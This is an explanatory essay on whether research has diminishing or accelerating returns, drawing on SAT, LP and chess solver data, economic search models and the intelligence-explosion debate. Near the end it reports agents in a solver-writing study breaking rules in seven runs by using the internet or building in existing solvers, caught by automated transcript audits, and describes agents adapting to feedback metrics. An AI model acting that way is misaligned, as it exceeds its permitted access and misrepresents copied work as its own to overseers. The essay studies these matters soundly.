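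Moore's law probably overstates the hardware gain for these solvers. Doubling every two years would make computers about 1,000 times as fast in twenty years, but Koch and colleagues found that a newer computer ran the same LP and MIP software only about 20 times as fast, over a similar period. If hardware also made SAT solvers 20 times as fast, and algorithms contributed an equal speedup, algorithmic efficiency doubled every 4.6 years and the simple ratio falls from 4.17 to 1.8. The actual ratio may be somewhat higher, because the old computer in the Time Leap Challenge was slower than the one Koch and colleagues used. Grace's competition data, with the same growth in research input, give a ratio of about 2.6.

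The estimate for linear programming has a better basis because it uses the average ninefold speed-up that Koch and colleagues measured. That average leaves out the instances that the old solvers could not finish. The ratio also depends on the type of problem. Using their 50-fold speed-up for MIP would raise the simple ratio from 1.5 to 2.7 if research input had grown at the same rate.

**The number of researchers.** Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the people who published papers that the database OpenAlex classifies under each topic. This count is a rough measure of how many people improve solvers. Papers on satisfiability can include theoretical work that does not make any solver faster, while developers at commercial LP companies may publish little. Ideas can also come from neighbouring fields. If the number of people contributing to better solvers grew faster than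 this count, the estimate of r is too high, and if it grew more slowly, the estimate is too low.

Another reason to doubt the SAT estimate is its median value for λ of 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress more than four times as fast. Erdil and colleagues cite an earlier review of many studies, which found instead that each additional researcher contributes less than the last. The data also barely constrain λ, whose 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 11.3.

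### Evidence from chess and the wider economy

More detailed data can give a very different answer. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of progress between 2013 and 2024. They converted gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, into the increase in computing speed that would have produced the same gain, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes each day.

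Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, for a simple ratio of 2.4. Fitting the full equation to the data gave an r of 0.83, about a third of the simple ratio, with a standard error of 0.15.

The ratio can be too high because research produces progress even when research input does not grow. If the same ten people work on a program for ten years, its efficiency may rise considerably while research input grows by 0%, and dividing efficiency growth by input growth would give infinite returns. The ratio is reliable only when efficiency and input have both grown at steady rates for a long time, or when λ is large. For SAT and LP, the data are too sparse to show how large this error is.

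Epoch AI gives the chess result more weight than the other four because its data are better. An r of 0.83 is weak evidence against accelerating progress, but the standard error is large enough that the true value could exceed 1. Even at 0.83, progress would slow only gradually. With the fitted values of λ and β, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the last if research input were proportional to efficiency.

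The input in the chess data is also closer to computing power than to the number of researchers. A developer may have many ideas but can't tell which ones improve the program without running thousands of games. The result therefore does not show how much progress more developers would add if the total number of tests stayed the same.

For the US economy as a whole, estimates of r are much lower. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues obtained about 0.25 from the same data. But productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. Even with more than sixty years of data, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that this measure of research input had no effect on productivity.

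### Speed and problem size as measures of progress

All these estimates for solvers measure progress by speed. The returns look very different if progress is measured by the size of the problems that solvers can handle. Erdil and colleagues did not make the following calculation, but it uses their figures for SAT.

If solvers double in speed every two years, they become 1,024 times as fast in twenty years. A simple ratio of 4.17 then implies that research input grew by about 8% a year. Now suppose running time is proportional to 1.307^n, where n is the number of variables, and solvers can initially handle 100 variables. Twenty years of progress add

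ln 1,024 / ln 1.307 ≈ 26 variables

Growth from 100 to 126 variables is about 1.2% a year. Dividing this rate by the same growth in research input gives a ratio of about 0.14 instead of 4.17. The table repeats the calculation for other growth laws, assuming the speed-up is the same at every problem size.

| Measure of progress | Increase in twenty years | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1,024 times | 4.17 |
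| Solvable size, running time n | 1,024 times | 4.17 |
| Solvable size, running time n³ | 10 times | 1.39 |
| Solvable size, running time 1.24^√n, from 1,000 | 4.1 times | 0.85 |
| Solvable size, running time 1.034^n, from 550 | 1.4 times | 0.19 |
| Solvable size, running time 1.307^n, from 100 | 1.3 times | 0.14 |

The same research can therefore appear to have returns far above 1 or far below it. When running time grows exponentially, the ratio also depends on how many variables solvers could already handle. With a growth base of 1.307 and a starting point of 1,000 variables, it would be about 0.015. The ratio would be higher for research that reduces the growth base or exploits structure in a problem.

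Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that grows exponentially when research input does, since the Jones equation assumes this relationship. By that standard, speed is a better choice than solvable size for problems with exponential running time. But the measure that fits the equation may not be the one that matters to users. A company that schedules the same number of flights every day benefits directly from speed, but even a thousandfold speed-up may not help a mathematician find the next Schur number, because that problem is much larger than the last.

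Grace makes a similar point about chess, where each doubling of a program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine but adds only a roughly constant amount to its Elo rating. Progress that slows on one measure can always speed up on another. To predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, Grace recommends measuring progress in the same unit as research input.

For AI research, that unit could be the amount of research work a fixed stock of computers can do. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so speed is the relevant measure. Solvable size would be misleading, because a 26% increase in the size of solvable problems does not mean that only 26% more AI researchers can run.

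But more AI researchers may not be enough if some tasks are beyond their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the returns to greater efficiency, which increases the amount of work AI can do, from the returns to greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. In its model, whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the smaller of the two returns, which must be greater than 1. For example, if AI systems could write code and run experiments but couldn't choose good research questions, running ten times as many of them would leave people with the same bottleneck, and speed alone can't show whether AI would overcome it.

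### Estimates for AI software

The debate now centres on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress accelerates without additional computers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that this was plausible, partly citing estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Davidson's organization, Forethought, has used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which allows for anything from a marked slowdown to rapid acceleration.

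*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

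Chan and colleagues use these figures to estimate how quickly AI progress would accelerate once AI did all the research:

1. They average the central estimates for the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long.
3. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.
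4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency, this happens within about 17 months.

A year's progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks. But the result depends on λ and β separately. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, reaching this point would take about 23 months. Under Chan and colleagues' values, infinitely many doublings would take about 19 months, so the equation must stop holding soon after the acceleration they describe, if not before.

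Chan and colleagues list several reasons why r could be lower than these estimates. One is that Ho and Whitfill measured the computing power needed to train an AI system, whereas the number of AI researchers that existing computers can run depends on the computing power a trained system uses. More efficient training could still help by making a more capable system possible, but nobody knows how many additional researchers that improvement would be worth.

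Some of the apparent returns to research on AI software may have come from larger computers, because computing power was growing quickly while the software improved. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers use a lot of computing power but much smaller gains when they use little. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. If the number of computers stopped growing, software might therefore improve more slowly than the historical figures suggest.

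Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements after a model's initial training and better tools that let it search for information or run code. Counting AI researchers also treats them as interchangeable. One exceptional researcher may have an idea that thousands of average ones would miss, so a headcount could greatly understate what a more capable model contributes.

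The Jones equation may also fail when research input grows very quickly. Economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could increase research input many times over within a few years. Some work has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a month and the next one depends on its result, even a million researchers cannot finish both in a day. The equation has no such limit, so it implies that enough additional researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

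### Computing power as a research input

A more basic objection is that researchers need computing power for experiments. AI could greatly increase the amount of research labour, but if the supply of computers stayed fixed, all the AI researchers would have to share the same capacity for testing ideas.

Ho and Whitfill tried to account for this using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of AI training improved about threefold. They gave computing power a weight of two thirds, based on its estimated share of research spending, and labour a weight of one third:

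research input = (computing power)^(2/3) × (labour)^(1/3)

This combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r was about 0.96. If AI increases only labour, its effect is one third of that, or about 0.32. The same adjustment reduces Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three areas of AI from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Progress would then slow down instead of accelerating.

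This formula assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) also consider cases in which substituting between labour and computing power is easier or harder. If substitution is easy, for example because researchers can learn enough from theory and small experiments, the usual threshold of r = 1 applies. If it is hard, no amount of labour can raise total research input above a certain limit. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could eventually cause explosive progress without AI.

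The limit on research input could still be high. In an example from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson assumes that labour and computing power are somewhat hard to substitute for each other. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast, but at that pace a year's progress would take less than two weeks. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of how easily labour can replace experiments in AI research.

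The answer may depend on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues note that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest AI systems, the available data are evidence against a software intelligence explosion. More efficient software would not remove this constraint by itself, because although it would make experiments cheaper, developers would also use it to train larger systems, which would then require larger experiments. However, researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, and AI might improve these predictions.

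Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of historical data. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Another would test whether improvements found on small systems also work on large ones, but this could require the computing power of a leading AI company, which few researchers have.

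Experiments of this kind would be much cheaper with SAT solvers, which can run on a single processor core. The SAT Museum is also a better record of progress than the single growth rate Erdil and colleagues used. But it does not record how many hours of work or how much computing power went into each solver. Without that information, researchers cannot determine r, even from a complete history of solver performance.

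## Models of research as a search over combinations

The Jones equation allows progress to become harder but does not explain why. Other economic models derive the difficulty from the search itself. In these models, researchers look through possible ideas, much as a solver looks through assignments, and keep the best one they find. How much a larger search helps depends on how many ideas they can test and how rare the very good ones are.

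### Combinations and the capacity to test them

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones and compares research to breeding new plants by crossing existing varieties. In this invented example, researchers start with 100 ideas. In each round they test every pair they have not yet tried, and one pair in a hundred gives a new idea.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas |
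|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 6,225 | 62 |
| 3 | 212 | 11,191 | 112 |
| 4 | 324 | 29,960 | 300 |
| 5 | 624 | 142,050 | 1,420 |
| 6 | 2,044 | 1,893,570 | 18,936 |

The sixth round alone increases the number of ideas about tenfold. But every test takes work. If the researchers can test only 5,000 pairs a round, they find about 50 new ideas each time, however many pairs are waiting. If their capacity grows by 3% a round, the number of new ideas they find each round also grows by 3%. Weitzman concludes that potential ideas are abundant and that the ability to turn them into usable ones ultimately limits growth. Charles Jones, who proposed the Jones equation, points out in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) that once this ability is the limit, the number of combinations has almost no influence on the growth rate in Weitzman's model.

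### The best of K draws

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum tried to explain why the number of people in US research had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In the model, each attempt at a new technique is a random draw from a probability distribution, and only a draw that beats all earlier ones counts as a breakthrough.

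Breakthroughs become rarer whatever the distribution looks like. Among the first K independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the K-th draw sets a record with probability 1/K. The expected number of records is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58

The first 1,000 draws produce about 7.5 records, and the next 999,000 produce only about 6.9 more. To keep setting records at a constant rate, researchers must increase the total number of draws exponentially. This fits a constant rate of patenting alongside a growing number of researchers.

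The size of each improvement depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how quickly better ideas become rarer. Suppose draws follow an exponential distribution, so the probability that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x). Out of K draws, K·e^(−x) exceed x on average. That average is 1 when x = ln K, so the best draw is typically around ln K. Squaring K only doubles this typical best draw, because ln(K²) = 2 ln K.

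In a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail, the probability of exceeding x is x^(−α) for some constant α. The same calculation gives K·x^(−α) = 1, so the best draw is around K^(1/α). The table also includes the normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Draws | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
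| 1 billion | 6.0 | 20.7 | 32,000 |
| 1 trillion | 7.0 | 27.6 | 1 million |

Each time the number of draws grows by a factor of 1,000, the best result from the exponential distribution rises by 6.9, while the best result from the Pareto distribution is multiplied by 32. With a normal distribution, each such increase adds less than the one before. Kortum therefore had to assume a Pareto tail to get exponentially growing productivity from exponentially growing research.

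Whether a distribution has a heavy tail can depend on the unit of measurement, because the logarithm of a Pareto-distributed number follows an exponential distribution. Suppose researchers try many solver designs at random, and the largest number of variables each design can handle in an hour follows an exponential distribution. If running time is proportional to 2^n, where n is the number of variables, the designs' speeds follow a Pareto distribution. The largest solvable size then grows with the logarithm of the number of designs tried, while the highest speed grows as a power of that number.

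### Combinatorial growth with a thin tail

Jones shows that steady growth does not require a Pareto tail if the number of draws grows fast enough. An idea in this model is a recipe, meaning any selection from N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. If their productivities follow an exponential distribution, the best recipe has a productivity of about

ln 2^N ≈ 0.69 N

The number of recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, which cancels the logarithm. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the productivity of the best recipe. With a normal distribution, the best draw grows roughly as the square root of ln K, so productivity would grow by about 1% a year. With a Pareto distribution, productivity would grow faster than exponentially.

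In Jones's model, research adds ingredients, and all the recipes they make possible then count as tried. With 100 ingredients, that is about 10³⁰ recipes. If someone has to test each recipe separately, an exponentially growing number of researchers can only increase K, the number of recipes tried, exponentially, and the best result from a thin-tailed distribution rises by a constant amount each year.

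Steady growth in the model therefore depends on finding the best recipe without testing most of the others. Solvers can sometimes do this. Concorde proved that a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea was optimal after examining 2,121 subproblems, although there are more than 10^367,000 possible tours. On formulas that encode the factoring of large numbers, however, SAT solvers did no better than trying every candidate.

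The two models also differ in how often records occur. In Kortum's model, K grows exponentially, so the number of records per year is constant. If K = 2^N, the number of records per year grows as fast as the number of ingredients. Patents are an imperfect count of such records, since patent offices do not require an invention to beat everything before it. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, says there is still little empirical evidence on combinatorial innovation.

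### Rugged landscapes

Kortum and Jones treat draws as independent, but recipes that share most of their ingredients often give similar results. Researchers can therefore start from a good design and change one part at a time. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed a model of such searches in the 1980s, and economists later applied it to technology.

A design in this model has N parts, and each part comes in two versions. A part contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 that depends on its own version and on the versions of k other parts. The design's value is the average of its parts' contributions. If we think of value as height, the possible designs form a landscape that becomes more rugged as k increases.

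With 100 parts and k = 0, no part affects any other. A researcher can test each part separately and keep the better version. This takes about 100 tests and gives the best possible design, which has an average value of about 0.67. If k = 99, changing one part redraws every contribution, so even designs that differ in only one part have unrelated values. A design is a local peak if none of the 100 possible single changes improves it. Each design has a 1/101 chance of being a local peak, so there are about 10²⁸ of them.

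In the second case, about 50 of the 100 single changes to an average design are improvements. Each step to a randomly chosen better design roughly halves the number of improvements left, so finding the next one takes about twice as many tests. After six or seven steps, the search is usually stuck on a peak. A typical peak has a value of about 0.57, compared with about 0.8 for the best design.

In 2000 Kauffman, José Lobo and William Macready used such a landscape to study how far from its current technology a firm should search. A firm with poor or average technology does best by trying very different designs. Once it has a good design, a distant one is unlikely to be better, so the firm should make small changes. The returns to search still diminish, even though the draws are no longer independent.

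Modern SAT solvers also combine small changes from local search with larger jumps from restarts. How well such methods work on research problems depends partly on how strongly the parts of a problem interact. Engineers can reduce these interactions by dividing a machine into modules that can be improved separately. But weak interactions do not guarantee an easy search, since SAT remains NP-hard even for formulas whose variables fall into clearly separate groups.

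### The case for logarithmic returns

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction author, uses computational complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. The main example is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has increased by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but simulating molecules exactly is still feasible only for systems with a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to N² for a system of size N.

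Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and so on, for a total gain of at most a factor of two. In the original version of the post, the AI could only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that the AI could copy itself and lose nothing.

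The ceiling in the revised version follows from Naam's unstated assumption that each generation starts from nothing. Let the original team have intelligence 1, and let the work a designer does in one generation be proportional to its intelligence. Reaching intelligence I takes work proportional to I². The table compares Naam's series with one in which each generation adds its work to that of all earlier ones.

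| Generation | Starting from nothing | Building on earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Eventually | 4 | No limit |

When work accumulates, intelligence rises by a nearly constant amount each generation. This corresponds to r = 0.5 in the Jones equation, so there is still no explosion, but intelligence no longer has a ceiling. Naam also considers exponential difficulty, which would slow progress much more.

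A post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) describes another possibility, that designing better machines is like computer chess, where linear gains need exponentially more computing. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would be roughly proportional to T log T after time T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The post leaves open whether machine design is like chess in this way.

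In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for this pattern in five fields. They compared each system's results with the computing power it used.

| Field | Gain associated with ten times as much computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale |
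| Oil drilling by BP | 43 percentage points in the success rate |

Differences in computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in results. The chess data run from a 1957 program that played at a beginner's level to a superhuman 2019 program that used roughly 10⁸ times as much computing. The growth of the search tree may explain why gains require so much more computing. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million.

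These figures are weaker evidence for logarithmic returns than they appear. Algorithms improved over the same decades, so when different programs are compared, some of the gains attributed to computing power may have come from better algorithms. According to an experiment that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program would have reached the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level a few years later. The relationship in the drilling figure cannot hold indefinitely, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

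The Elo scale is also logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds by about four. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore multiplies the odds by about four, so returns that look logarithmic in rating points follow a power law in odds, with an exponent of about 0.6.

### Testing the objections on solvers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an institute for AI safety research, argues against the logarithmic view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). On this view, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Yudkowsky points to processes with very different growth laws. Intel's spending on chip research and the computing power of its chips both rose exponentially, for example, but computing power rose faster. Human brains are only about four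 times as large as those of chimpanzees, and evolution did not take ten times as long for each new advance.

Such examples rule out a universal logarithmic law, but they do not show which law AI research would follow. The comparison with chimpanzees is especially hard to use because evolution changed the brain's design as well as its size. Yudkowsky's and Gwern's replies about how search works are easier to check, since solvers do most of the things they describe.

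Researchers can choose their problems, just as investors can put money where it earns the most. Yudkowsky expects an AI to avoid obstacles in the same way. Gwern adds that people can change a problem to suit the available methods, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people do. MIP users likewise avoid formulations that solvers cannot handle. But this advantage shrinks as the easy problems run out. Once the old MIP solvers had solved the easy instances, running them much longer solved few more. Some goals also require solving a specific problem. For example, no other result can substitute for the sixth Schur number.

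Solvers benefit greatly from reusing earlier results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, clause learning roughly doubled the number of hardware families whose running time grew only linearly. Research may benefit even more, because a theorem or a laboratory technique can help with many different problems, while a solver's learned clauses apply only to one formula or its close variants. But reuse does not remove every exponential limit, as the pigeonhole formulas show.

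Reuse also takes time, because nobody can build on a discovery before someone has made it. Yudkowsky argues that this is why Intel can't produce new chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. He thinks human science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, though he blames this mainly on institutions, which AI systems might not share.

Approximate answers often take far less computation than exact ones. By 2007, the largest travelling-salesman tour that researchers had proved optimal had 85,900 places. In the same year, according to Gwern, they had a tour of 1,904,711 places that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. An approximate answer is enough for an engineer who needs a good wing or a good schedule. Near misses are worthless for other problems. A number close to a prime factor does not break a code, and a proof with one false step does not establish its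 theorem.

Even finding a nearly optimal solution can be hard. In a 3-SAT formula where every clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed share is NP-hard, even for formulas that have a solution. Naam raises a different worry, that an AI using approximate methods to design its successor might get a wrong answer.

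Many real problems, like most of the hardware families, have structure that makes them much easier than the worst case. Yudkowsky describes human intelligence partly as an ability to use the regularity of a search space. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, supports this reply. Gwern mentions AlphaFold 2, a 2020 system that predicts the shapes of proteins by learning from known ones, without simulating their atoms exactly. Hash functions are the opposite case, because their designers try to remove all usable structure.

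A small gain in performance can also be very valuable. Gwern gives the example of a shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent. If better planning removes the last 1% or 2% of waste, its profits rise by a much larger percentage. Small advantages can add up over repeated contests too. At the ratings Gwern uses, the chess program Komodo would score 94% against Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of best-of-five matches.

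Solver benchmarks cannot test this reply directly, because they measure time and problem size, not what an answer is worth. The value of a gain varies greatly between uses. An airline might save money every day with a plan that is 1% cheaper, while proving that a tour already within 0.1% of the optimum is exactly optimal may have no practical value. In codebreaking, nearly all the value can come at the end. For example, inverting 43 of MD4's 48 steps does not let an attacker invert the full function.

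### More search and better methods of search

The logarithmic argument is most convincing when the search method stays the same. The best-of-K calculation describes this case, because every draw takes the same effort and comes from the same distribution. The small gains from larger computing budgets in the 2026 SAT Competition also fit the argument, although the solvers differed somewhat between tracks.

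Research can also improve the search method, which changes how much effort a draw takes or the distribution it comes from. For example, new MIP solvers quickly solved many instances that the old ones had failed to solve in a full day on the same machine.

Chess shows how large the difference can be. Yudkowsky gives Deep Blue a rating of about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations per second, and gives the later program Deep Rybka 3 a rating of 3,202 at 2.4 billion. By Thompson and colleagues' estimate, cutting the computing power to a fifth should have lowered the rating by about 170 points, but it rose by about 500. Better methods therefore contributed about 670 points, as much as a nearly 600-fold increase in computing power would have. This figure is rough, because Deep Blue ran on specialized chips and the two ratings come from different sets of opponents.

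Finding better methods is also a search, and its returns may diminish too. If researchers find algorithms by random draws, they must try exponentially more of them to keep setting records at a constant rate. But speed improvements often multiply. If each new method makes a solver 10% faster, seven of them nearly double its speed, and a constant flow of such methods makes speed grow exponentially. Estimates of r measure the combined effect of both.

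The history of solvers does not settle which effect will dominate. MIP algorithms improved steadily for two decades, though Koch and colleagues expect diminishing returns. The best guarantee for 3-SAT had barely improved for fifteen years when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, but their methods are too slow for practical use. A better method may therefore exist even after a long plateau, and a theoretical breakthrough may not bring a practical gain.

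If AI systems improve the methods that produce their successors, small differences in the returns to research can lead to very different growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the usual economic equations leave out some possibilities. In the table, A measures AI capability, and the first row is the case from the Princeton post.

| Rate at which A grows | Result over time |
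|---|---|
| Proportional to log A | Slightly faster than linear |
| Proportional to A | Exponential |
| Proportional to A · log A | Faster than exponential, but finite at every date |
| Proportional to A^1.1 | Infinite at a finite date |

Equations that make growth proportional to a power of A, as the Jones equation does when AI does the research, leave out the third case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a limit that does not depend on the returns to search. A can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to build each new generation shrinks towards zero. If every generation required a three-month training run, capability could still grow extremely fast, but it would be finite at every date.

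## Trials in which AI systems do the research

Since 2025, researchers have let language models write and improve solvers with little human help. Some of these trials record how much effort each improvement took and how many attempts failed, which the competition archives do not. Estimates of returns to research lack this information.

### SATLUTION

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe SATLUTION, a system developed largely at NVIDIA. It uses agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs over many steps. The agents began with the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, including the winning version of Kissat and the symmetry-breaking solver BreakID-Kissat. They then repeated this cycle:

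1. A planning agent reads the code and the results of earlier versions, proposes a change and writes down what it should achieve.
2. A coding agent makes the change.
3. The system compiles the new solver and runs it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
4. The solver runs on harder formulas with known answers, and separate programs check its solutions and proofs.
5. If it passes, a cluster of 800 CPU nodes runs it on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, which takes about an hour.
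6. The agents receive the results. A better solver replaces the current best one, and the system turns any new kind of failure into a rule against repeating it.

Yu and colleagues ran 70 cycles, starting from human-written rules that explained basic SAT techniques, required proofs and banned code aimed at particular formulas. Eleven versions crashed on some formulas, four failed the checks on answers or proofs, and nine were much slower than before. In an earlier trial without these rules, 15 of 20 cycles failed or made the solver much worse. Part of the success therefore came from human knowledge, which the number of cycles doesn't measure.

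The testing used fairly little computing time. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, 70 runs of the benchmark take at most 4.4 CPU years, not counting proof checks, whereas finding the fifth Schur number took 14 CPU years.

Yu and colleagues then tested the solvers on the 2025 competition formulas. The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of 400, while that year's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 on the same machines. The best version's lead of 13 formulas is similar to the winners' leads over the runners-up in 2023 and 2024. It must have solved at least nine of the 62 formulas whose answers the organizers did not know. Faster machines may have helped, since AE-Kissat-MAB solved only 327 in the competition.

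Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners "human-designed", but language models had also helped to improve AE-Kissat-MAB, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, its developers, Ding, Luo and colleagues, describe a system that evolves a population of solvers and uses several models, including DeepSeek-R1, which analyses strategies. The comparison was therefore partly between two AI-assisted solvers.

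The agents received results only for the 2024 formulas, so their lead on the 2025 formulas suggests that they had found generally useful improvements rather than overfitting to the 2024 set. However, the 2025 formulas were not a fully independent test. Only 184 of the 400 were new submissions, according to the SAT Competition's summary. The rest came from earlier competitions, and the language models may have seen some of them, or discussions of them, in training.

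The agents also adapted to the measures they received. Yu and colleagues withheld PAR-2 scores for the first 33 cycles because they feared that the agents would find tricks to improve them. While the main measure was the number of formulas solved, the solvers improved mostly on unsatisfiable formulas. Once the agents saw PAR-2 scores and more detailed running times, they concentrated on satisfiable formulas of medium to high difficulty.

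Yu and colleagues plot the solver's PAR-2 score on the 2024 formulas after each cycle. The score improved quickly in the first five to ten cycles, partly because the agents combined strengths of the five starting solvers, and more slowly after that. The solver overtook AE-Kissat-MAB on these formulas at around cycle 50 and was clearly ahead by cycle 70.

The curve flattens partly because of how progress is measured. If no solver can solve 60 of the 400 formulas, a solver's PAR-2 score cannot fall below 1,500 seconds, however fast it becomes on the rest. The feedback also changed after cycle 33, which makes early and late cycles hard to compare. And the curve shows progress on the formulas the agents used as feedback, so it may overstate the later gains on new formulas.

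The agents mostly refined and combined known techniques. They added symmetry breaking, stored each clause's watched alternatives more compactly, and had the solver determine by trial and error during its search how much effort to spend on vivification. The code grew by more than 10,000 lines, and the changes were too entangled for Yu and colleagues to measure what each contributed.

### A new solver for each kind of formula

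Green and colleagues had agents write solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas with a common origin, such as one type of puzzle or one program-checking tool. The study covered 189 families from more than twenty years of competitions. For each family, three agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked separately, each with a different proof format. Each agent saw 80% of the family's formulas and had up to two hours to submit as many as ten versions for testing. The researchers kept the solver that did best on these formulas and tested it on the remaining 20%.

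On each family of formulas, the specialist solver was compared with whichever of the last four competition winners suited that family best. The time limit was 600 seconds, and the PAR-2 score counts an unsolved formula as twice that, or 1,200 seconds. The specialist had a better score on 121 of the 189 families. On average, its score was 12 times better, or five times better when the time for checking answers was included.

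Many specialists identified the problem that the formula encoded and solved that problem directly. One recognized formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved by counting that the rows could not hold all the rooks. On the binary-tree-parity family, the specialist's score was about 323,000 times better. The worst possible score is 1,200 seconds, so the specialist must have averaged less than four milliseconds.

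Gains this large suggest that the specialists exploited structure, but Green and colleagues did not test how running times grew with formula size, so some of the gains could come from a large constant-factor speedup.

The specialists used no new algorithms. The agents drew on published methods, many of which help with so few formulas that nobody had thought them worth adding to a general solver. Like the jump in CPLEX's speed in 1998, these gains came partly from a backlog of earlier research. Cheap labour can use up such a backlog quickly, and progress may then slow.

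The next table shows how the average result changed with the money spent. The average includes all three agents for each family, so the improvement is smaller than for the best of the three.

| Stage | Time | Cost | Improvement in PAR-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version submitted | 28 minutes | $10.63 | 1.71 times |
| End of the run | 1.5 hours | $37 | 4.40 times |

Spending 3.5 times as much made the average improvement 2.6 times as large. If the improvement follows a power of the cost, the exponent is about 0.76, so doubling the budget would make the improvement 1.7 times as large. But many other curves fit two points, and the runs ended too early to show where the gains would stop. Green and colleagues also found that the result depended much more on the family than on the amount spent, so the average may not describe either the families that were easy to specialize in or those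 that were not.

Results on the training formulas carried over well to the held-out formulas, where the median score was only 1% worse. The largest failure was on a family in which one held-out formula had renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any formula the agent had seen in training. On that family, the specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the competition winner, but 14 times better when that formula was excluded.

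Agents broke the rules in seven of the 567 runs, either by going on the internet or by building an existing solver into their own. The researchers found these violations by having other models search the transcripts and code, then reran the seven. Without such an audit, copied work would have counted as the agents' own research.

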